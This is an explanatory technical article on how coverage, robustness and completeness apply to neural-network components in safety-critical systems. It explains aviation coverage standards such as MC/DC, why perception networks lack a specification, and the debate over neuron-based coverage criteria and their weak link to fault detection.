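# Coverage, robustness and completeness as verification properties for machine-learning components

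## Verification properties and why trained networks lack a specification

Engineers check coverage, robustness and completeness before they accept safety-critical software, whose failure can injure people or do other serious harm. Coverage is the share of something, such as the requirements or the lines of code, that a set of tests has reached. Robustness is the ability to keep working correctly when inputs are faulty or conditions are harsh. Completeness means that nothing is missing. The terms come from conventional software engineering, where a programmer writes down what the software does. Engineers now also apply them to machine-learning components, the parts of a larger system that get their behaviour from training on data. A common example is a neural network that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera images.

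Verification properties transfer badly from conventional software to neural networks. A developer can run one test on a neural network and truthfully report 100 per cent coverage of the code that computes its output, even if the network is useless. Most of these problems arise because a perception network lacks a specification.

### What verification needs

Verification means showing, by test or by proof, that a system has a stated property. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, describes the usual procedure for formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. The procedure takes a description of the system S, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ of what the system must do in that environment. It checks the combination of S and E against Φ and produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is a concrete situation where the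 system violates the specification.

One of their examples is an automatic emergency brake. A camera at the front of the car feeds pictures to a neural network, the network reports the objects in them, and a controller acts on the report. The car slows or doesn't, the scene changes, and the camera takes the next picture. The specification for this whole loop fits on one line of temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

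G [ car moving ⇒ distance(car, object) > Δ ]

G stands for "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. Nothing can be proved without the environment model, E. If a pedestrian can suddenly appear one metre ahead, no brake can keep the distance above Δ, so E has to include limits on how fast people walk, how slippery the road gets and so on. Engineers write down part of E as the operational design domain (ODD), which states the weather, light, speed and other conditions under which a component has to work.

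For a component on its own the scheme shrinks to a formula. Let f be the function that the network computes. A safety property, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines it, then has the form

x ∈ P ⇒ f(x) ∈ Q

so that whenever the input lies in the set P, the output lies in the set Q. P does the work of the environment model and Q that of the specification. Someone has to supply both from outside the network.

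### How engineers check conventional software

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the V-model that safety engineers have traditionally followed. They work from requirements through design and code to testing, aiming to catch errors early, when they cost least to fix.

Civil aviation verifies software against explicit requirements. DO-178B, since replaced by DO-178C, was the main way developers got airborne software approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the process. A safety assessment of the system first gives the software a level, with A the most critical. Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, and write code that traces back to them. Testers also write their test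 cases from the requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs, and check that every requirement has a test.

Requirement-based tests can still miss parts of the code. A programmer can implement a requirement to set x to twice y as `2 * y`, `y + y` or `y / 0.5`, and the test writer may not know which. Programmers also add structure that no requirement mentions. Such code may never run during the tests, and it may do something nobody intended. After running the tests, engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code's internal parts that the tests exercised, and investigate any parts that were missed.

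The strictness of the coverage requirement depends on the level. Levels A to C require statement coverage, which means that every statement runs at least once during the tests. This is a weak requirement because tests can meet it and still miss a wrong operator. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a line of code that divides z by x if x > 1 *and* y = 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 executes the division, but it would also do so if the programmer had typed *or* by mistake. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, which means that every decision (a true-or-false expression such as "x > 1 and y = 0") is true at least once and false at least once during the tests.

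Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision's conditions are its elementary true-or-false parts, and MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Take the decision "A or B". The tests (true, false) and (false, false) produce both outcomes, which is enough for decision coverage, but B is false in both, so a program that omitted B would pass. Adding (false, true) gives MC/DC. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. In a sample of avionics code that Hayhurst and colleagues cite, two decisions had 36 conditions or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at a hundred tests a second would take about 22 years. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the 2011 edition of the guidance retains MC/DC for software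 of the highest criticality.

In this scheme, structural coverage measures tests derived from the requirements and is not a method for creating tests. This rule matters a great deal for neural networks. When there is a gap in coverage, the tester may not read the code and invent an input that reaches the missing line, because any extra test must also come from a requirement. A line counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it. Hayhurst and colleagues say that tests derived from the code alone give no information about whether the code does what it should.

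Coverage is the extent to which a verification activity has met its objectives, usually expressed as a percentage of requirements or of code structure. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) uses the conventional definition of robustness, the degree to which a component functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A temperature reading of minus 400 degrees Celsius, for example, would be an invalid input. Engineers use completeness more loosely, to describe software that implements every intended function, requirements that omit no needed behaviour, and testing that has gone far enough, which structural coverage helps to measure. All three properties depend on a written description of the intended behaviour, without which "correctly" in the definition of robustness has no meaning.

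### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the definition. Neuron i in a layer multiplies each incoming number xⱼ by a weight aᵢⱼ, adds up the products together with a constant bᵢ, and passes the sum through an activation function g:

outputᵢ = g(bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

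A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, the final layer gives one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output, and serves as the example from here on:

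```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

The label is A if y is positive, otherwise B. The network has so few weights that one can work out by hand what it does. The output y is positive exactly when x1 + x2 is positive and also larger than x1 − x2, and x1 + x2 is larger than x1 − x2 exactly when x2 is positive. So the label is A when x2 and x1 + x2 are both positive, and B everywhere else. This proves the property "if x1 and x2 are both positive, the label is A", but examining the weights cannot establish whether A is the *right* label for those inputs.

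Nobody chooses the weights of a real network by hand. In supervised learning, developers collect m pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its correct label, and pick a loss function ℓ that grows with the size of the network's error. Training is then the search for weights w that make the average loss small. Seshia and colleagues write the quantity as

L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λR(w)

where the extra term λR(w) favours simple settings of the weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights to bring L down, and in a large vision network there are millions or billions of them. The National Academies point out that the loss rarely reaches zero, and that a network with zero loss on its training data can still go wrong on the next picture.

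### The missing specification

The loss formula contains examples and labels but no definition of a pedestrian. No one knows how to write that definition in terms of pixels, because people vary in size and posture, and may wear dark coats or be half hidden behind a van. Bollig notes that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably no longer need the network. Seshia and colleagues call formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" for tasks that mimic human perception, and Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion about images and text in *The CAISAR Platform*.

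Developers have data instead of a specification. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson argue in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) that the data encode the requirements, because they describe the desired relationship between inputs and outputs. However, unlike a specification, which defines what is correct for every input in its scope, a data set does so only for the inputs that someone collected and labelled.

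It is also hard to trace a requirement to the code of a trained network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, lists this among the obstacles to approval. People cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, so there is little for a requirement to trace to. Bollig illustrates the problem with two small networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. In the first, every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs. A reader can check this, because one neuron computes how far x1 exceeds x2 and the other two together add x2 back. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79. That looks like a decent approximation to the maximum, at least on these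 inputs. But even though the requirement is clear, a reader cannot tell which part of "return the larger number" the 1.13 implements.

Some networks do have specifications. A network that sorts lists has the same specification as any other sorting program. For a network that decides on loans, a specification can at least require that a higher income, all else being equal, never turns an approval into a rejection. Collins Aerospace has built a compact network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots in place of a slower algorithm, and that algorithm can presumably supply the expected answers. Specifications are most lacking in perception, where Seshia and colleagues think neural networks have had their biggest impact.

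Specifying the whole system does not specify the network either. The emergency brake has a precise specification, and Seshia and colleagues have used such system-level properties to derive constraints on the network's inputs. But they say these constraints only narrow the search for counterexamples, so the network still lacks a specification.

Researchers therefore verify the properties they can state. One is that a classifier should keep its label when the picture changes slightly, which can be expressed exactly in mathematics without defining a pedestrian. Alberti and colleagues give this as the reason why work on verifying networks has concentrated on this property, called local robustness. Robustness conventionally means working correctly despite invalid inputs or stress. In local robustness, the altered picture is as valid an input as the original, and the label need not be correct.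 A network that labels every picture "pedestrian" is perfectly robust in this sense because its answer never changes.

### Full code coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is still measurable without a specification, since the count takes only the code and some inputs. A programmer might write the example network like this, with one shared function for the ReLU:

```
function relu(z):
    if z > 0:
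        return z
    else:
        return 0

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
h2 = relu(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2
```

With the input (0.5, 1), the first call receives 1.5, takes the "if" branch and returns 1.5. The second call receives −0.5, takes the "else" branch and returns 0. The output y is 1.5. Every statement has run, and the code's only decision, z > 0, has been both true and false, so this input achieves 100 per cent statement and decision coverage. Since the decision has just one condition, it also achieves 100 per cent MC/DC.

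(A strict assessor would object that the rule for the label, y > 0, is a decision as well. Under DO-178B a decision need not sit in an if-statement. Covering it takes a second test that ends in label B, such as (0.5, −1). So the one-test result holds for the code that computes y, and the program as a whole needs two tests.)

The single test establishes very little, because h2 was zero and the weight on h2 therefore did not affect the result. If the last line were changed to y = h1 + h2, the test would still give 1.5, label A and full coverage. Yet the altered network gives (0.5, −1) the label A, whereas the original gives it B. Testing that second input would expose the difference only to someone who already knows that B is correct, and knowing that requires the missing specification.

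Code coverage is even less informative for larger networks, because the code hardly grows with them. The same loop multiplies inputs by weights whether the network has six weights or six billion, both before and after training. The weights determine the network's behaviour, but code coverage does not measure them because the program reads them from a file as data.

Coverage in ordinary testing also relies on an unstated assumption that inputs which exercise the same code will behave alike, so that one can represent the rest. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) lists this among the assumptions that fail for networks. It already fails in the example, where (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) cover exactly the same lines in the computation of y but get opposite labels.

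*DeepXplore* (2017), which describes a testing tool of the same name, reports that ten randomly picked inputs gave 100 per cent line coverage of the Python code for each network tested. The same inputs gave at most 34 per cent neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold.

Aviation specialists had drawn the same conclusion by October 2019, when the First Workshop of Assured Autonomy held a panel on safety, verification and certification. *Panel Summaries and Notes*, by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, records the panel's view that one test case can satisfy the code-coverage metrics of DO-178C for a neural network, and that it "tells us almost nothing" about whether the network classifies inputs correctly. Bezzecchi and colleagues repeat the claim, explaining that every input exercises every neuron to some degree. This is compatible with the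 34 per cent figure, which counts a neuron only once it passes the threshold. Darren Cofer sat on the panel and co-wrote the later paper, so the two sources are hardly independent, but the claim can be checked by arithmetic.

The car industry has a similar mismatch. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, prescribes software inspection and conventional structural coverage. Borg and colleagues held a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks).

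Even if the code were written with a separate if-statement for every neuron, full MC/DC would be either trivial or intractable, depending on the activation function, according to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). Tanh has no branch, so any single input covers everything. ReLU has a branch at each neuron, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, which is presumably what the paper means by "intractable". Strict MC/DC does not require all these combinations, however, and in the example network the inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) are enough to send both neurons both ways. Other researchers have changed what they count. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), for example, applies the idea of MC/DC to neurons instead of conditions. Such counts may have merit, but they cannot reveal code that no requirement called for, as structural coverage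 does in an aircraft program, because that depends on having requirements.

The same few words also have other meanings in work on neural networks, some of them unrelated to testing:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coverage of code | Share of statements, decisions or conditions that the tests exercise |
| Coverage of neurons | Share of a network's neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold |
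| Coverage of operating conditions | Share of the situations in the ODD that the tests or the data include |
| Coverage in conformal prediction | How often a set of candidate answers contains the true one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that outputs such sets, and its coverage has nothing to do with how thorough the tests were |
| Robustness, conventional | Correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions |
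| Robustness, machine learning | The output stays the same, or nearly so, when the input changes slightly |
| Completeness of a verifier | Given enough time, the tool settles every property that a user puts to it |
| Completeness of requirements | The requirements leave out no behaviour that the component needs |
| Completeness of data | The data set contains examples of everything that the requirements and the ODD call for |

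## Coverage measured inside the network

Code coverage leaves out the weights, which determine what a network does. Since 2017, software testing researchers have tried to fix this by counting neurons instead of lines of code. They record how each neuron responds during the tests and report how much of the network's internal activity the tests trigger. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such methods. The measures resemble structural coverage but have no link to requirements, and there is only weak evidence that tests with high scores find more faults.

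### Counting active neurons

*DeepXplore* introduced the original measure, neuron coverage, the share of neurons that some test drives above a threshold t. For a test set S and a network with the set of neurons N,

NC(S) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ S}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, and the vertical bars give the size of a set. The reasoning is an analogy. A statement in a program transforms the results of earlier statements and passes them on, and a neuron does the same with the outputs of earlier neurons. A neuron with a low output has little influence on the next layer, so one that stays low throughout the tests resembles a line that never ran.

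The paper illustrates the danger with an imaginary network that tells faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. A picture of a clown would activate both, and the network might call it a car, but random testing would hardly ever include a clown. This is a good argument for testing unusual combinations, but neuron coverage doesn't count combinations. An ordinary face and a red car, tested separately, would cover both neurons without a clown.

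Full neuron coverage can mean little, as the small example network shows. The input (1, 0.5) gives h1 = 1.5 and h2 = 0.5, which both exceed a threshold of zero, so this one test achieves 100 per cent coverage. The output y is 1 and the label is A. The test never produces label B, which the network gives on five-eighths of the input plane. As with full code coverage, the test would not detect a change of the last line to y = h1 + h2.

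### What a coverage criterion has to provide

Engineers use coverage to see what they have not yet tested and to decide when to stop testing. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from a textbook by Ammann and Offutt, in which a coverage criterion is a rule, or a collection of rules, that imposes specific test requirements on a set of tests. In statement coverage, each statement in the program is a requirement, which is met when a test runs it. The number of requirements is finite, and the coverage score is the share of them that the tests have met.

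Kim and colleagues expect any such score f to have three properties. Adding tests must never lower it, so f(X) ≤ f(Y) whenever the test set Y contains all of X. The order of the tests must not affect it. It must also have a known maximum, because otherwise testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Neuron coverage has all three properties, but its weakness is the list of items to be covered. The condition that neuron 4,017 exceed 0.5, for example, isn't derived from any requirement. If the tests don't meet it, there is no requirement for the engineer to go back to, as there would be for an unexecuted line in an aircraft program.

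### Dividing up each neuron's range

*DeepGauge* (2018) replaced the single threshold with finer counts. The tester first runs the training data through the network and notes the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, called lowₙ and highₙ. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester cuts the range between them into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(S) = Σₙ (number of n's sections that S reaches) / (k × |N|)

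Boundary coverage counts departures from the range at either end, and strong activation coverage only those at the top:

NBC(S) = (|{n : out(n, x) < lowₙ for some x ∈ S}| + |{n : out(n, x) > highₙ for some x ∈ S}|) / (2 × |N|)

SNAC(S) = |{n : out(n, x) > highₙ for some x ∈ S}| / |N|

The same paper proposed top-k neuron coverage, the share of neurons that ranked among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

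Finer sections make the list longer without making it more relevant. Suppose both hidden neurons of the example network ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and k test inputs each have x2 just above zero and x1 in the middle of a different section. Then h1 is slightly more than x1 and h2 slightly less, so across the k inputs each neuron's value falls in every section. The inputs give 100 per cent k-multisection coverage however large k is, but h1 is always larger than h2 and the label is always A.

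Boundary coverage has the opposite difficulty, because high scores can be impossible to reach. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so if its training minimum is zero, no input can go below it. In the example network, boundary coverage therefore cannot exceed 50 per cent. Where high scores are possible, they come from inputs that push neurons outside the range seen in training. These inputs may be rare but important road scenes or pictures that no camera would take, and the score is the same for both.

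### Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* carries MC/DC over to networks by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next as a decision. In its sign-sign version, a neuron has sign +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The tests cover a pair (a, b), with a in one layer and b in the next, if they include two inputs x and x′ for which

- a has different signs on x and x′,
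- every other neuron in a's layer has the same sign on both,
- b has different signs on x and x′.

The score is the share of such pairs that the tests cover. Three variants replace one or both of the sign changes with a large enough change in value. The paper also proves that neuron coverage is the weaker criterion, so a test set with full sign-sign coverage has full neuron coverage.

This criterion does catch the missing label in the example network. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (0.5, −1) cover the pair (h1, y), because h1 switches off, h2 stays on and y falls from 1 to −1.5. The inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −0.2) cover (h2, y), because h2 switches on, h1 stays on and y falls from 1.5 to −0.4. Since y has to change sign, a test set must produce both labels to reach 100 per cent.

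Some coverage criteria require a very large amount of computation. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, worked out how the computation for each criterion grows. Neuron coverage takes one comparison per test and neuron. Sign-sign coverage compares every test with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tests, and also with the square of the number of neurons. For 10,000 tests on a ResNet50 image classifier with 26,570 neurons, their formulas give roughly 3 × 10⁸ steps for neuron coverage and 7 × 10¹⁶ for sign-sign coverage.

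Other criteria count larger groups of neurons. Combinatorial coverage considers every combination of on and off states among t neurons of a layer. A layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 such combinations for t = 2 and about 1.3 million for t = 3. Path coverage follows chains of neurons through successive layers, and the number of chains also grows exponentially. Causality-aware coverage, which requires less computation, treats the network's connections as a graph of causes and effects and measures the share of connections that a statistical test can recover from the neurons' behaviour on the test set.

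### Surprise relative to the training data

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo took a different approach in 2019. They argued that a good test set should range from inputs much like the training data to very unfamiliar ones. Their surprise adequacy is a number for each input that expresses how far the neurons' outputs lie from those seen in training. One version estimates how likely the outputs are, given the training data. Another compares the distance to the nearest training example of the same class with the distance to other classes. A later one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average in units of the usual spread:

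SA(x) = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here a is the list of neuron outputs for x, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those outputs over the training examples of the class the network assigns to x.

Surprise adequacy has no upper limit, so it is not a coverage criterion by itself. To get surprise coverage, the tester chooses a maximum U, divides the range from 0 to U into m buckets of equal width, and computes

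SC(S) = (number of buckets that contain SA(x) for some x ∈ S) / m

The buckets are a finite list of requirements, but the list depends on U. If a test set fills 80 per cent of the buckets and has no values above U, doubling U at the same bucket width reduces its score to 40 per cent.

The likelihood and distance versions compare each test with all the training data. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) report that the distance version took more than 12 hours for one test set on ImageNet, which has about a million training pictures in 1,000 classes, while faster criteria took minutes. They also explain that the Mahalanobis version does not scale to ImageNet because it needs a covariance matrix for every class, with an entry for every pair of neurons. For a ResNet50 with 27,560 neurons, these matrices would hold about 760 billion numbers, or roughly three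 terabytes at four bytes each.

### NeuraL Coverage

Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which they presented at a software-engineering conference in 2023. NLC has no thresholds, sections or buckets. It uses the covariance of two neurons, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise and fall together, negative if one rises as the other falls, and zero if they show no such relation. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its output spreads. With m_l as the number of neurons in layer l,

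NLC(S) = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where i and j run over the neurons of the layer. A test set scores high if it makes the outputs vary widely and together.

| Criterion | What it counts | Cost beyond running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons that some test drives above a threshold | Tests × neurons |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of each neuron's training range that some test reaches | Tests × k × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
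| Boundary coverage | Ends of the training ranges that some test goes beyond | Tests × 2 × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
| Strong activation coverage | Upper ends of the training ranges that some test goes beyond | Tests × neurons, plus a pass over the training data |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons for which two tests show an isolated effect | Tests² × neurons² |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood, distance) | Buckets of surprise values that some test falls into | Tests × training examples × neurons |
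| Surprise coverage (Mahalanobis) | The same buckets | Storage of neurons² numbers for each class |
| NLC | Nothing countable; it adds up covariances | Tests × the sum of the squared layer sizes |

### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues begin their case for NLC by arguing that thresholds discard information about neuron outputs. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits and plotted the outputs of two of its neurons. Each digit formed a cluster with its own shape and position. Pictures of the digit 1 alone drove both neurons above the threshold, so neuron coverage was complete after one digit out of ten. Counting single neurons also misses how the neurons in a layer work together, and a neuron below the threshold can still affect the prediction.

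They drew up eight requirements from these observations. A criterion should reflect the continuous values of the outputs, the correlations between neurons, how a layer's outputs spread, and where those outputs are dense or sparse. It should also be able to use the training data, run as fast matrix arithmetic, update with little computation as tests arrive, and have no settings to tune. Of the 13 criteria they compared, only NLC met all eight, which is less impressive because they also designed NLC.

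Their experiment is more informative. Nobody knows the true coverage of a test set, so they built three test sets that they thought they could rank by diversity. The first was an ordinary test set. For the second, they made slightly altered copies of 100 of its items until they had as many items as the original, and for the third they made ten times as many. They reasoned that a good criterion should rank the ordinary set highest, followed by the large set of copies and then the small one. On a network that judges the sentiment of film reviews, NLC gave 1,280, 133 and 11, in that order. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.19, 2.55 and 1.00 per cent over the training data, which ranks the large set of copies first. Apart from NLC, only distance-based surprise coverage, at one of its settings, produced the expected order.

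Kim and colleagues reply that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower the variance it measures. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had seen this problem and update the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. In the opposite order, the score reaches 100 and stays there.

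The effect also appears in real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, and the highest and lowest NLC differed by 0.8 to 4.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and by 7.5 to 10.4 per cent on ImageNet. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't judge from a score of 1,280 whether to continue testing.

Two further objections concern the formula. Adding up absolute covariances discards their pattern, so a layer in which neuron 1 varies with neuron 2 and neuron 2 with neuron 3 can get the same score as one in which only neurons 1 and 3 are linked. Adding up the layers' scores lets one layer dominate, and in every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the total. A layer's share can also be arbitrary. In the example network, multiplying the weights going into h1 and h2 by ten and dividing the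 weights coming out by ten leaves y the same for every input but increases the hidden layer's NLC a hundredfold. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which preserves more of the pattern, but concede that it would not fix the basic defects.

They also reject the assumed order of the test sets. They argue that diversity differs from coverage, since a very diverse set of odd cases can leave the ordinary ones untested. Diversity also depends on how one measures it. They compared how often neurons took each value and found that altered copies of 100 randomly chosen pictures closely matched the full test set, while altered copies of 100 similar pictures differed from it about 200 times as much.

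Yuan and colleagues had used a second ordering, in which an ordinary test set should score higher than a smaller set of pictures altered in ways that leave the predictions unchanged. Only NLC produced this order. Kim and colleagues checked the assumption with 101 mutants, copies of a network into which they had deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary tests exposed 44 mutants and the altered pictures exposed 46. This shows that the assumed order can fail, though a difference of two mutants on one data set is weak evidence that altered pictures make better tests.

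Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, two of the critics, are also inventors of surprise adequacy, a competing measure. But readers don't have to trust them on the objection about order, because anyone can check the arithmetic. Ren and colleagues independently repeated the diversity ranking, the kind of test that had been NLC's main support, with language models, and NLC did worst. Its two versions, with and without the rule about rising scores, ranked diversity correctly in 3 of 6 comparisons on classification tasks and 1 of 4 on text generation. The other criteria did so in 23 of 27 and 17 of 18, respectively.

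Yuan and colleagues did not present NLC as a percentage. They hold that coverage of a network is not comparable to coverage of a program, and that developers should make the value as high as they can. NLC may be useful as a score for comparing test sets or guiding a search, and Kim and colleagues accept this apart from the problem with order. An engineer can't use it to determine which requirements the tests have met, or when they have met them all.

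### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A criterion with an arbitrary list of requirements could still be useful if tests that score high on it also find more errors. Early evidence seemed to support this. *DeepGauge* applied four attack techniques to five networks on two data sets to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err. Adding these examples to the tests clearly raised coverage, and *DeepGauge* concluded that its criteria could indicate whether testing was adequate.

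The enlarged test set in that experiment contains more errors, but it also contains more inputs, and inputs with unusual alterations. Any of these differences could raise coverage.

Several studies from 2019 to 2022 were critical of coverage measured inside the network. Guo and colleagues report that Zenan Li and colleagues found in 2019 that test sets with high coverage succeeded mostly because they were produced by searching for adversarial examples. On natural inputs, coverage based on neuron outputs had no significant correlation with the error rate. In 2020 Yizhen Dong and colleagues found only a weak correlation between coverage and measures of robustness. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated inputs to raise neuron coverage and concluded that doing so could harm other properties, such as how natural the inputs looked. Kim and colleagues add that this study also found negative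 correlations between neuron coverage and fault detection.

Also in 2020, Shenao Yan and colleagues compared a generator guided by coverage with one that attacks the network directly. Zhou Yang and colleagues later extended the comparison to more data sets and networks. The direct attack found more errors, and higher coverage did not improve the quality of the networks.

Later results are more favourable to surprise coverage. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ming Yan and colleagues, who kept the size of the test sets fixed and varied the share of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the share of errors, but coverage under criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Another 2024 study found that surprise coverage also indicated natural errors better than neuron-based criteria did. In 2025, however, Zhou and colleagues found that correlations between coverage and errors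 changed with the size of the test set, the data and how they defined an error. The survey concludes that increasing structural coverage does not necessarily improve error detection. Most of this research used image classifiers, often small ones. LeNet, a simple network, appears in 50 of the 89 papers.

Ren and colleagues extended the question to language models and added a control that *DeepGauge* had lacked. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either adversarial versions, which changed the model's answer, or noisy versions, which had similar alterations that did not. In one of their illustrations, misspelling "How" as "Htow" leaves the answer the same, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes it. If coverage responds to errors, the adversarial texts should raise it much more than the noisy ones.

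Adversarial texts raised coverage only slightly more than noise did. In models of the type that includes Llama-2, boundary coverage rose by 0.221 with adversarial texts and by 0.216 with noise, and strong activation coverage rose by 0.226 and 0.218 respectively. Averaged over criteria and models, errors added only 0.32 per cent beyond the effect of noise. The difference was statistically significant for most criteria other than NLC, so errors do seem to have some effect on the neurons, but it is far too small to help anyone find the errors.

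The example network suggests why. The inputs (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) get the labels A and B. The first gives h1 = 1.01 and h2 = 0.99, and the second swaps these values. Whether the network is right depends on which neuron has the larger value, but counting each neuron's values separately shows almost no change. In a large network, too, a small change to the input can shift the values of many neurons without affecting the answer, or shift a few values slightly and reverse it.

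Coverage did better as a measure of diversity. Ren and colleagues ranked test sets by diversity, using the design that Kim and colleagues had criticised, and coverage gave the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. In a separate experiment, they compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of that class, and 5,000 texts divided equally between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases. A tester who has the labels could count the classes instead, so measuring diversity this way is mainly useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label.

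The models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters and were released between 2018 and 2023. They are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the computation needed to measure coverage grows with the number of neurons.

### Coverage as a guide to new tests

Defenders of these criteria can accept most of these criticisms and still use coverage to guide test generation. A tester can measure coverage while generating inputs, keep the ones that raise it, and alter those further. This technique, called coverage-guided fuzzing, is commonly used to find bugs in ordinary programs. It can work even if 100 per cent coverage has no clear meaning, as long as increases in coverage help guide the search.

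*DeepXplore* already worked in a similar way. It searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and also made several networks disagree. The disagreement identified the errors, so nobody had to label the results. It found thousands of them. In one, a steering network correctly turned left when shown a picture of a road, but turned right into a guard rail when the picture was slightly darker. The paper warned, though, that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors.

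Ren and colleagues measured what coverage contributes by itself. They began with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 texts that changed the model's answer. Keeping variants that raised neuron coverage produced 1,604, a negligible gain. Boundary coverage produced 1,815 and strong activation coverage 1,801. Using all three together produced 2,045, which is 29 per cent more than random changes, but took about 265 seconds more computing time. The comparison fixes the number of variants but not the time, so the advantage might shrink if random generation could use those seconds too.

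Yuan and colleagues report that fuzzing with NLC finds more errors, and more kinds of errors, than fuzzing with the older criteria, and does so with more natural-looking inputs. Kim and colleagues call this part of the work properly designed, though they object to the rest.

Internal measurements can also flag unusual inputs while a system is in use. Guo and colleagues describe a method by Rossolini and colleagues that measures how far an input pushes neurons outside their training ranges and converts this into a confidence score. It is uncertain whether such signals work better than simpler ones. Ma and colleagues in 2021 and Weiss and colleagues in 2022 compared ways to choose which inputs to test or label first, and both found that the network's uncertainty about its answer worked better than coverage. But Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that distance-based surprise coverage did better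 than uncertainty when ranking ordinary inputs.

### Why no threshold has a justification

A rule such as "accept the network at 90 per cent neuron coverage" depends on the level at which a neuron counts as active and the percentage of neurons the tests must activate, and nobody has a sound basis for choosing either.

The threshold above which a neuron counts as activated can greatly change the measured coverage. Using the same 5,000 texts, Ren and colleagues measured neuron coverage of 97 per cent for Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.25, 60 per cent at 0.5 and 37 per cent at 0.75. Coverage for BERT, an older language model, fell from 100 to 83 per cent. Ren and colleagues recommend higher thresholds because coverage soon reaches its maximum at low ones, but they leave the exact value to manual tuning. Yuan and colleagues also found that results were highly sensitive to such settings and that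 there was hardly any guidance on choosing them.

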